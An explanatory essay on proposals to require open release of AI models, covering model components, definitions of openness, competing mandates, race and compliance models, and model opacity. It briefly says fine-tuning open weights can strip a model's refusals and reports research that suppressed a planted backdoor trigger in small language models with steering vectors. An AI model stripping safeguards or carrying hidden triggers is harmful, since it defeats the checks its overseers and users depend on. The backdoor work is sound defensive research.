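# Requiring Open Release of AI Models as a Safety Measure, and What Developers Know About How Their Models Decide

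## What an AI model is made of, and what "open" can mean

A release mandate is a legal duty to publish an AI model or some of its components. Supporters argue that outsiders could then check the most capable models, known as frontier models, for dangers, and that no company could secretly get far ahead of its competitors. Opponents answer that publication removes the means of preventing misuse and is irreversible. A developer can hold all the data, code and numbers that make up a model and still not know what procedure the model uses to produce its outputs, which complicates both positions.

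What a mandate could achieve depends first on which parts of a model the developer would have to release. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, have several parts, each useful for different things.

### How a language model comes about

Developers begin with text, which they cut into tokens (words or fragments of words). The training set of Olmo 3, a model from the American non-profit Ai2, contains six trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and code, according to The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. Someone with the data can search it for private records, copyrighted books, or questions from a test on which the model later did well. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) mentions an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in one widely used open dataset. The data does not show which passages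 shaped which behaviour. Developers also often filter a dataset with other models that they keep private, so some of their choices can stay hidden even when the dataset is public.

The architecture is the layout of the calculation. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by its weights, the numbers set during training. An engineer who has the architecture can write software to run the model and estimate the cost of running it. But the engineer can't learn anything about the model's behaviour from the architecture, because before training the weights are random, and so is the output.

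The training code sets the weights. In the first phase, pretraining, the task is to predict the next token. Given the tokens so far, a model with weights $w$ assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the code computes a loss, averaged over all positions $t$ in the text:

$$L(w) = -\,\text{average}_t \; \log p_w(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is 1.61; at 0.8, it is 0.22. The code then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this over the whole training set. Nobody chooses individual weights or writes rules for grammar or chemistry. The learned procedure is the computation that remains in the weights at the end. A person with the training code, the data and enough computing power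 can repeat the run and check the developer's account of it.

A pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further on example conversations. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and the code adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Post-training can change a model substantially without a new pretraining run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI built its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by giving the earlier Kimi K3 more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the score on the company's internal test of long coding jobs rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. An outsider who had only the pretraining data and code would know nothing about post-training, including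 what the scorers rewarded.

The result of both phases is a file of weights. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion of them and uses about 104 billion at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without dealing with its maker, as Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* pointed out when Moonshot published K3, a download of 1.56 terabytes. They can also watch and alter the model's internal activity, which is called white-box access. Users of a closed model have only black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. People with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of data, possibly to remove its refusals. The file does not show what data the model was trained on, and it does not lay out the learned procedure in a form people can read.

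A chatbot is more than its weights. The company adds a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before whatever the user types, as well as filters that screen what goes in and comes out, and logs that let staff look for abuse. A published file of weights includes none of these safeguards, though they can matter as much as training. In July 2025 the company xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days, as Nobel and colleagues recount, the chatbot was calling itself "MechaHitler". Reading a system prompt shows what the company asked for, but not how well the model complies. Access to the filters lets testers look for gaps, but it lets attackers do the same. The logs are the best record of what happens in real use, but they contain other people's conversations.

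### Eight components

Nobel and colleagues, an engineer and two law professors, sort all of this into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application through which people use the model, and the human labour behind it. Each component can be more or less open regardless of the others, which they call "differential openness". They complain that policymakers argue over whether AI should be open or closed when they should ask which component is open, how far, and for what purpose.

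The list usefully includes hardware and labour, which most people would leave out and which no download contains. Hardware is on it because a model that only a few data centres can run is closed to nearly everyone in practice, whatever its licence permits. Labour is on it partly because contractors, many of them in Kenya, India or the Philippines, rate model outputs for reinforcement learning and so help decide how a model behaves.

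The paper also surveyed ten well-known models, most of them from 2025. Developers had published the weights of six. Only one of these, Nvidia's Nemotron 4, came with its training code and part of its training data, and no developer had published running logs or performance records for any of the ten. In ordinary usage, then, an "open" model is a file of weights and the code to run it.

### Open-weight, open-source and fully open

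An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published anything else. A fully open release adds the training data and the training code, and usually weights saved at earlier stages of training. The term "open-source AI" is disputed. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that companies often apply it to any model with downloadable weights, even one with restrictions on commercial use.

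The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition in 2024. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. Those freedoms mean little without the materials, so the developer must also supply the form of the system that people would prefer to work on when modifying it. For machine learning that comprises:

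- the parameters, such as the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Data information means a full description of all the training data that covers where it came from, how the developer obtained and selected it, how people labelled it and how code filtered it. The developer must also list all data that is publicly available or that third parties supply or sell, and say where to get it. For data it cannot share, the developer needs to provide only the description. The same requirements apply to anything released as "open source weights", so a file of weights alone does not qualify for that name.

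Many other models fail the definition because of their licences. Under Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months must reach a separate agreement before any commercial use. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 has a similar clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Both clauses conflict with the freedom to use a system for any purpose without permission. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed, including an earlier Olmo and Google's T5, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed.

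The rule on data is the most contested part. In the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation reports the critics' case: without the data itself nobody can fully reproduce a system, and transparency and security suffer. It has a legal reply and a practical one. Hospitals cannot hand out patient records, some laws let a developer train on a text but not pass it on, and what counts as public domain varies from country to country. An article at All Things Open adds that a duty to publish datasets could push developers into breaking copyright law, and would confine open models to smaller datasets than their closed rivals use. The practical reply is that the volunteers who worked on the definition judged the training and data-processing code more important for modifying a system than the data. (The organisation is a little stricter in these answers than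 in the definition: it writes there that developers must share any data that others may lawfully copy and pass on, where the definition requires a list.)

The practical reply seems right about modifying a model but largely irrelevant to inspecting one. The abuse images were found because someone could search the dataset, and an honest description of its sources and filters would probably not have revealed them. People who want release for oversight therefore have more reason to demand the data than engineers who want to build on the model do. The legal reply is stronger once publication is compulsory, because a developer that cannot share its data can do without the label "open source" but cannot opt out of a statute.

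Two "open" models can differ greatly in what their developers release, as Kimi K3 and Olmo 3 show. Moonshot had not disclosed K3's training datasets when it announced the model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot later published the weights, a technical report and parts of its infrastructure code. Ai2's team says in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that its release includes the data, code, intermediate weights and training logs. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* gives the licence for Olmo 3.

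| Component | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro (open-weight, 2026) | Olmo 3 (fully open, 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.8 trillion weights (K3.1 Pro) | 7 billion or 32 billion weights |
| Final weights | Public for both | Public |
| Weights from earlier stages of training | None reported | Public |
| Training data | Undisclosed at K3's announcement | Public |
| Training code | Parts of the infrastructure (K3) | Public in full |
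| Documentation | Technical report (K3) | Technical report and training logs |
| Licence | Moonshot's own, with revenue conditions (K3) | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence |

Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* notes that an outsider can retrain Olmo 3 from scratch, but that it lags behind the top frontier models. K3.1 Pro does not lag by much. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. So people worried about dangerous capabilities have less reason to inspect Olmo 3, even though its release is more complete.

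Governments have not settled on one meaning either. Qiu and colleagues compare three texts. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure duties, but the exemption does not cover products that make money. Singapore's framework for generative AI calls for all the code, documentation and data needed to retrain the model. A bill in the US Congress mentions open-source models without defining them. A law that only required developers to "open-source" their models would leave room for the same disagreement over what they must release.

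### Where the comparison with software fails

Much of the case for openness comes from software, where openness has a good record. Anyone can read the Linux source code, find a fault, propose a repair and rebuild the program. This works because source code is where programmers write down the steps the computer will take. Suppose a bank's program refuses any loan whose repayments would exceed a third of the applicant's income. A line of the source code compares the two figures, and an auditor can find it. If the bank instead trains a neural network on its past decisions, the auditor opens the file and finds millions of numbers, none of them labelled "income". She has to infer the steps from experiments, and the network may not follow any simple rule.

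Weights and compiled programs are both unreadable files of numbers, but the Open Source Initiative rejects the analogy that treats training data as the source code for weights. A person writes a program's source code, and a computer can reliably turn it into the same program again. A model's data and training code describe a search but not what it found, and even the model's developers have trouble replicating a training run.

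The comparison with software holds up better for modification. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and anyone with K3's weights and enough hardware could modify it in a similar way. Programmers read and change the same text, but people can change a model's weights without being able to read them. Publication therefore removes opacity from secrecy, where outsiders do not know how a system works because its owner withholds information, but opacity from complexity can remain even after a release as thorough as Olmo 3's. Users of Olmo 3 can see the intermediate text it produces before an answer and the record of its training, but neither is the procedure it learned, so The Decoder overstated the case when it wrote that they can see exactly how the model reaches its conclusions.

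Nobel and colleagues find that AI also differs from open-source software in who holds the components and why they release them. Volunteers and academics built much of the early open-source software, whereas in AI large companies decide what to open, often for competitive advantage. Meta's free Llama models, for example, undercut rivals who charge for access. Chipmakers, cloud providers and owners of data control parts of the system that the developer rents or licenses, so a duty on the developer alone would not apply to them.

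### Four choices for any mandate

Whoever drafts a release mandate has to decide which models it covers, which components the developer must publish, when, and to whom.

Whether the law covers a model could depend on the computing power used to train it, its test results or its number of users. With any such threshold, the law would still have to specify whether K3.1 Pro, which shares a pretraining run with K3, counts as a new model. It would also have to specify whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, which matters a great deal if the aim is to prevent a secret race.

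The components that a mandate covers should depend on its purpose. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a woman in a wheelchair at night. Investigators would want the training data to see whether it contained enough night scenes and wheelchair users, the weights to test how the system responds to such a scene, and the car's operational records. A mandate limited to weights would leave them without the training data and the operational records.

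A developer might have to publish a model before offering it to customers, on the same day, or after a delay. Moonshot first offered K3.1 Pro through its own apps and promised the weights by 4 November 2026. A delay lets the company find faults while its safeguards still work, but a long delay means outsiders check a model the company has already replaced. A developer cannot recall copies of the weights, so mistakes in timing are hard to correct.

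A developer could give access to the whole public or only to a chosen group of regulators, auditors and researchers, which is known as structured access. OpenAI, for instance, gave the UK's AI Safety Institute controlled access to its o1 model before release. A duty to publish weights to everyone would still leave the licence terms open. A developer could meet it by posting its weights under a licence like K3's, which would require a large cloud company to get the developer's permission to use them.

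## Proposals to require open release, and the incentives they would create

Few people have proposed a release mandate in enough detail to specify which models and components must be released, when, and to whom. The plainest proposal is *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), dated 12 September 2026. That day, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, had committed the company to hosting outside evaluators and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. The letter urged him to call instead for a law requiring companies to release open weights for any model they offer to the public. Anthropic would have to publish the weights of its model Fable on the day of release, and OpenAI would have to do the same for Astra. Internal and research models would be exempt, though governments could still get access to them.

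Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask for much less. Under their rule, a developer could keep its frontier model closed if it published a small "analog" one to three months after the frontier model came out. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many weights. It would come from the same family of architectures, be trained on the same data, and then be distilled, meaning trained to imitate a larger model's outputs.

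Two later proposals use "release" more loosely, so that a closed chatbot would count and open weights are not required. Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, would limit companies to publicly released models for their own research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a company from using a model to build its successor until the public had been using that model for at least 90 days. Both proposals cover the internal models that Gold leaves out.

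| | Full open weights | Small analog | Released models only | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All that a company offers to the public | Released frontier models, as existing laws define them | All that a company uses for its own research | All that a company uses to build a successor |
| What the company provides | The weights | The analog's weights, a description of its data, and its training scripts or equivalent documentation | Public access | Public access |
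| When | Day of release | One to three months after deployment | Before research use | At least 90 days before work on the successor |
| To whom | Everyone | Everyone, under a permissive licence | Users | Users |

Gold's letter does not mention licences, so terms like Moonshot's for Kimi K3 would satisfy it. The analog proposal specifies a permissive licence but lets developers forbid military or surveillance use, which the Open Source Initiative's definition does not allow.

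Open release could also be required because of what a model was trained on. Antipov (2026), in *Хватит халявы* ("No more freebies"), reports that researchers have devised a legal mechanism to bind closed models to open-source rules if they were trained on open-source code. The reasoning is that companies that benefited from shared code should give something back. This is an argument about fairness, and the rule would be a poor way to select models for release if the aim were safety. It would cover a harmless code-completion tool trained on open-source code, but a dangerous model could be exempt if its developer had licensed all the training data.

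### Whether other regulation ends in capture

Gold wants the law because it would slow AI development down. The argument has three premises:

1. Any other regulation of frontier models ends in capture, meaning that it comes to serve the companies it should restrain.
2. Open weights remove most of the profit from having the best model.
3. With less profit to win, companies race less.

The letter makes a real argument only for the first. The other two are implicit in Gold's remarks that the law would "actually slow things down" and would require a sacrifice from Anthropic.

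The argument for the first is that only the leading companies understand the technology well enough to write rules for it, so they help write all of them. On this view, each incident adds a rule and nobody ever removes one. Big companies can afford the lawyers and compliance staff, smaller ones fall further behind, and the rules end up protecting the leaders.

Some of the politics of 2026 fits this pattern. *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (Iaso, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Masnick (2026), on the news site Techdirt, describes an open letter that Nvidia organised in July against limits on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic, which had never released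 an open-weight model, did not sign. Masnick complains that Anthropic would ban everything that makes open models good. A neutral-looking rule can indeed burden open developers more because, as AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out, a company that controls who uses its model can comply with licensing or liability rules much more easily than one that has given the model away.

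But the record doesn't support Gold's claim that every alternative ends this way. Governments do remove rules. President Trump, for example, revoked the executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023. Upadhyay and colleagues list that order, along with California's bill SB 1047, among the measures that failed because critics said they would hold back innovation. And according to AI Frontiers, large technology companies protested when the Biden administration made developers report the results of their safety tests. They would have had little reason to protest if they had expected the requirement to entrench them.

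Gold's law would also need drafting, probably with help from the same companies. The drafters would have to decide whether a version built for one corporate customer counts as "offered to the public", and whether a company whose product passes each question between five models must publish all five. An advantage of Gold's rule is that anyone can check whether a file is available for download. Confirming that the file contains the same model the company is selling takes more work.

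### Profit, and what the companies are racing for

The second premise is plausible up to a point. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can run the model and sell access for less than the developer charges, because it has no training costs to recover. Upadhyay and colleagues note that Meta has reported no measurable loss of revenue from giving Llama away, but Meta makes its money from advertising, so its experience is a poor guide for a company that depends on selling access to models.

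Economists have long argued that firms invest in new ideas partly because they can expect to monopolise them for a while. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applies this to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom grants that a rule forcing developers to be open could reduce investment, but finds several reasons why they would still invest. A firm needs research of its own to make use of other people's. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a short lead. A firm may also own something that becomes more valuable when the idea is free, as a chipmaker does when models cost nothing. Openness also saves competitors from duplicating one another's work, which speeds everyone up. Bostrom concludes that the effect of compulsory openness on the pace of progress is ambiguous. (He was writing about source code and algorithms, but the reasoning carries over to weights.)

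The third premise depends on what the companies want. Patel thinks a leading company stands to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling more of its current models. If so, poor sales would do little to weaken the motive for racing. They could still reduce a company's ability to race, since training runs cost money and a company with less revenue has to raise more from investors. This is probably the best case for Gold's law, but Gold gives no figures to show how much of the next training run sales pay for or whether investors would make up the difference.

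### Models that stay inside the company

The exemption for internal models is a large exception to Gold's claim that the law contains nothing to "game or dodge". A company that did not want to give away its best model could stop offering it to the public, use it internally to write software, design drugs or do AI research, and sell the results. It could offer the public a weaker model instead.

Companies already have reasons to keep their models internal. Patel says a public release involves filters against misuse, user interfaces, arrangements with cloud partners, legal and press work, and extra training in skills that AI research does not need, such as making slides. This work delays recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. As progress speeds up, each week of delay also means a larger difference in ability. Patel therefore expects the gap between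 internal and public models to widen even without a new law. Gold's rule would give companies another reason not to release a model publicly, because they would lose exclusive control over it.

Brinton uses a chart by the evaluation group METR to estimate the gap at Anthropic. Between late February and late September 2026, the best model available to most employees led the best public one by an average of about 5 points on a capabilities index. The exempt models may also have fewer safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, reports a warning from the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning that developers have often not deployed safeguards on internal models. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before public release is not an adequate framework for AI. Such testing makes sense for cars and toys, where the main danger is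 to the customer. Gold's law has the same weakness when applied to AI, because it requires nothing until a company puts a model on sale.

Gold's law would weaken the competitive pressure on companies to release their best models. That pressure is strong today because a company that withholds its best model will lose customers to one that doesn't. Under the law, a company that published a better model would have to share the resulting business with every cloud provider that downloaded it.

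Brinton's and Patel's rules address the problem directly by tying internal use to public use. Brinton expects this to preserve companies' revenue and America's lead over China, but not to slow development enough by itself. Patel argues that if a company cannot trust its safeguards to stop a user from getting help with a bioweapon, it should not trust the same model to build its successor, which is a more dangerous job. In Patel's view, the problems a company must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve anyway.

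That is only partly right. Monitoring has to work in both settings, but a public model must also withstand thousands of strangers who keep rewording a forbidden request, whereas a company's own researchers are not trying to trick it into designing a pathogen. A model could therefore be fit for use by fifty vetted people but not by the public. The rule would then hold back a model because of a risk that internal use does not create, though people who want slower development may not mind. The rule would also be harder to enforce than Gold's, because inspectors would have to find out which models a company's researchers are using.

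The rules also work poorly together. Patel suggests that public models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use them to catch up during the 90 days. But if the weights were open, a rival could remove that refusal by fine-tuning.

### Rivals at home and abroad

Under Gold's law, every competitor would get a company's best model on the day it was published, and could study it, distil it or train it further. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). The law would eliminate that delay for models on public sale.

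It is less clear whether competitors could then overtake the leader. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that companies behind the frontier lack the computing power to turn an open model into a self-improving one, and that the leaders' internal models are far ahead and probably pulling away. If the argument holds, Gold's law would leave the followers close together, just behind the leaders' public models, and would do little about the leaders' internal ones.

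Gold does not discuss developers in other countries. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, according to Hedlin, who names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Their makers already publish, so an American law would require nothing new of them and would give them the weights of Fable and Astra. They could then stop publishing their improvements, and the United States could do little more than keep those models off its market. This is a side effect if the race that matters is between American companies, but if it is between countries, the law would take away the United States' head start and leave China free to keep secrets. The case for Gold's law would then depend on other governments passing the same law.

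### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that bears on whether closer competition would be dangerous. In it, $n$ teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety precautions $s$ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. Its AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1-s$. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. When $e$ is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

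Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning in a rival's place is worth $se$ to it, so it gains $\varepsilon se/\mu$. Against this, it wins one race in $n$, and its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

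$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at $s=1$ if the formula gives more than 1. A large $\mu$ means that skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little, so teams are careful. More rivals or more enmity make them less careful.

If each team knows only its own capability $x$, it chooses $s = x/(en-e+1)$, so strong teams take more precautions than weak ones. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and takes only as many precautions as its lead $\Delta$ over the second team allows, which is $s = \Delta/e$. In both cases $s$ again cannot exceed 1. For $\mu = 2$, the probability of disaster is as follows.

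| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information usually increases the danger, because a team has more reason to drop precautions when it knows a rival is close behind. But when both $\mu$ and $e$ are low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength.

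A release mandate would change several of these variables at once. Free weights make it cheaper to enter the race, which raises $n$, and they shrink the leader's margin $\Delta$. Publication also reveals how good a rival's model is, though customers and testers have mostly found that out if the model is already on sale. These changes would tend to increase the danger. But a mandate would also lower enmity, $e$, because a team that will receive the winner's model has less to fear from losing, and the table shows that this can reduce the danger a good deal. Gold's third premise fits the race model best as a claim about this effect. However, $e$ concerns the final prize, and Gold's exemption would let a company that built a transformative AI keep it for internal use. The losers would then have as much to fear as before.

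Brinton argues that the lag between internal and public models intensifies the arms race unnecessarily. But in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, showing rivals exactly where they stand generally raises the risk. Both claims can be true, because the model's teams never misjudge one another, whereas real companies may think a secretive rival is further ahead than it is.

Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, equal enmity between all teams, and capabilities that no policy can change. Their model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a mandate would slow any team down. It also leaves out users who might misuse what the winner builds. The model shows how incentives could work, but its percentages are not forecasts.

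### Pausing, and who holds power

Bostrom raises a similar worry without the algebra. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a safety method takes six months of extra work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would lose first place to a less careful competitor. The same applies to a method that makes the AI a hundred times slower. So openness takes away the option of pausing, which is a problem for Gold, who wants to slow development.

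The argument assumes that developers must do important safety work on the finished system, and that the leader would spend its lead on safety. Someone who doubts that the leader would do so has less reason to protect the lead. Bostrom notes that whatever developers publish long before the critical stage would have spread by then, so early openness does less to shrink the lead. But a developer that plans to stop being open later cannot credibly promise to share the benefits.

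The strongest motive for openness in much of this literature is the fear that a few companies will gain too much power. Bostrom partly agrees, because closer competition makes it less likely that one developer monopolises advanced AI. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, describe Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly and open models as the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses. They cite as precedents Linux, which broke Windows' hold on servers, and Android, which kept Apple from controlling the smartphone market. They also object that Anthropic reduced its most advanced model's capability when people used it to improve somebody else's model. AI Frontiers warns of "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent the tools they work with from a handful of firms. It cites 140,000 published derivatives of Llama and 160,000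 of Alibaba's Qwen as a sign of what people build when they can modify a model.

Neither piece proposes a mandate. Lambert and Xu oppose a ban, and AI Frontiers argues that the law should permit powerful open models by default. The case for a mandate would also have to show that companies will not publish enough by choice. AI Frontiers offers some evidence that they won't. By August 2025, OpenAI was publishing only models weaker than its best, and Meta had suggested that it might stop publishing its best ones.

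However, free weights would move power from those who train models to those who own the hardware, rather than spread it evenly. Bostrom thinks this would favour whoever is already rich and powerful, including governments, which may be better or worse than favouring whichever laboratory makes a breakthrough. A chipmaker organised the July letter in defence of open weights, and self-interest may have been part of the reason.

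Bostrom doubts some people's hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because copies of one design can share a flaw. An open-release mandate could make shared flaws more common if most companies found it cheaper to adapt the leader's published model than to train their own. Where attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered microbes, each additional holder of the technology increases the chance that someone will use it to attack.

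### Fines and withdrawal

All of this presumes that developers would obey. Qiu and colleagues study that question with a game between the developer of a general model and a specialist company that adapts it, and the two share the revenue. The developer chooses an openness level from 0 (no release) to 1 (everything public, without restrictions). A regulator sets a threshold $\theta$ and fines the developer an amount $p$ for staying below it. An open developer loses income from subscriptions and gains only in reputation. It complies if the fine is at least

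$$p = \theta\left(\delta + \frac{\alpha_0}{\alpha_1} - \epsilon - c\right)\alpha_1$$

where $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, $\delta$ is the developer's share of the revenue, $\epsilon$ is the gain in reputation and $c$ is the cost of running the model. A stricter threshold needs a larger fine. If the fine is too small, the developer pays it and stays closed, so both companies lose money and nothing becomes more open. If the threshold and the fine are both very high, the developer withdraws the model.

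The rule works best for weak models, where some openness lets the specialist improve the model so much that both companies gain. For strong models, which are the ones Gold has in mind, it can at most move income from the developer to the specialist. In the game, the developer of a strong model would lose money by opening it fully. A fully open developer earns $\epsilon\alpha_1 - \alpha_0$. With the values behind one of the paper's plots ($\epsilon = 0.15$, $c = 0.01$), that is positive only if $\alpha_0$ is below about 0.09, and the models in that plot run from 0.5 to 5.

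This follows largely from an assumption that the cost of releasing a model rises in step with its performance. Gold also asks only for weights, and Moonshot published the weights of a strong model without any threat of a fine. Qiu and colleagues leave out safety risks and competition between developers, and they assume that a withdrawn model is worth nothing to its maker. Under Gold's law, a company could keep using a withdrawn model internally, so withdrawal would be more attractive than it is in the game.

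### The small-model compromise

The analog proposal avoids most of these difficulties because it requires little of developers. The developer keeps its best model and most of its profit, and competitors get a research tool that is too weak to compete with that model commercially. For the same reason, the proposal would not slow the race, and Upadhyay and colleagues expect it to speed up innovation. Like Gold's law, it applies only once a company deploys a frontier model, so it would not cover models used only internally. Its value depends on whether the safety methods outsiders develop on the small model also work on the large one.

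The main evidence concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction, for instance towards refusing. Narmeen Oozeer, a co-author of the proposal, led an experiment on models with a planted "backdoor", a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. The team found a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a model with 0.5 billion weights, then trained a small network to translate it for two larger models, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights, the second from a different family. In those models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time. Across seven behaviours, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, translated vectors usually came within 5 to 10% of vectors made for the larger model.

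In a second study, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models of 1 billion or 3 billion weights into one of 8 billion, where the vectors had the same effect as the larger model's own. They also found that the tables that turn tokens into numbers have nearly the same geometry in models from 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite an OpenAI experiment in which a small model's outputs served as training labels for GPT-4. That experiment tested how much a strong model can learn from a weak teacher, not whether a repair found inside a small model works in a large one.

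None of this evidence comes from frontier-scale models. The largest model in which these studies tested a transferred vector has 8 billion weights, and a hypothetical frontier model of 2 trillion weights would be 250 times that size. The studies also covered smaller size gaps than the law would create. A model with 1 billion weights is 12.5% of the size of one with 8 billion, while the proposal caps the analog at 5% of the large model's size. Only the comparison of token tables spans a wide enough range, and it did not test a safety method over that range. The authors concede that frontier models may behave in ways that small ones never do, and that research on transfer is young.

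Translating a vector also requires access to the internal activity of both models. Outsiders would have access only to the analog's, so the developer would have to do the translation and report whether it had worked.

The proposal's cost estimate is for an analog smaller than its own size range allows. At 0.5% to 5% of the size of a model with 2 trillion weights, an analog would have 10 billion to 100 billion weights, but the estimate of \$92,759 is for one with 8 billion. That total consists of \$70,053 for training, \$12,290 for distillation, \$8,603 for safety training and \$1,813 for three years of hosting. If the amount of data stays the same, computing costs grow in proportion to size, and an analog with 100 billion weights would cost about \$1.1 million.

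The amount of data is the larger problem, because the proposal requires the analog to learn from the same data as the frontier model. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. The estimate allows 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training run. At 400 trillion calculations a second, a good speed for current hardware, that is enough to train 8 billion weights on about 170 billion tokens. The Olmo 3 training set has six trillion tokens. Training on all of it would cost about \$2.5 million for 8 billion weights and \$31 million for 100 billion, at the proposal's price per hour. A design that uses only some of its weights at a time would be cheaper. Frontier companies could pay these sums, but the claim that an analog costs about 0.1% of a frontier training budget holds only if the model is smaller than the proposed rule describes and trained on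 much less data.

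## What developers know about how their models decide

The case for a release mandate depends on companies knowing things about their models that outsiders don't, and on publication passing that knowledge on. Companies do know more than outsiders about the training data, the system prompt and unpublished test results, but they mostly can't explain the procedure a model has learned for making decisions, so they have little to publish about it.

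### Kinds of opacity

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's (2016) list of reasons why people cannot tell how a system works. The owner may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or it may be too large and complex for anyone to follow. Secrecy is sometimes the main obstacle, as with COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its documentation indicates that the calculation is not complex, so if a court ordered the program's publication, a statistician could probably explain any defendant's score. Moonshot has published the weights of K3.1 Pro, but nobody can explain the model's answers in that way.

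Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, further divide the opacity that comes from complexity into two kinds. A system is opaque in practice if a competent person could understand any part of it but would never get through all the weights and connections. Companies also retrain models within weeks or months, which may be too soon for anyone to finish reviewing the previous version. A system is opaque in principle if no human is in a position to understand it, for instance because nobody knows the relevant mathematics. Wood and Rebera think large language models are opaque in both ways. But "in principle" is a strong term to use when the obstacle is unknown mathematics, since someone may work it out.

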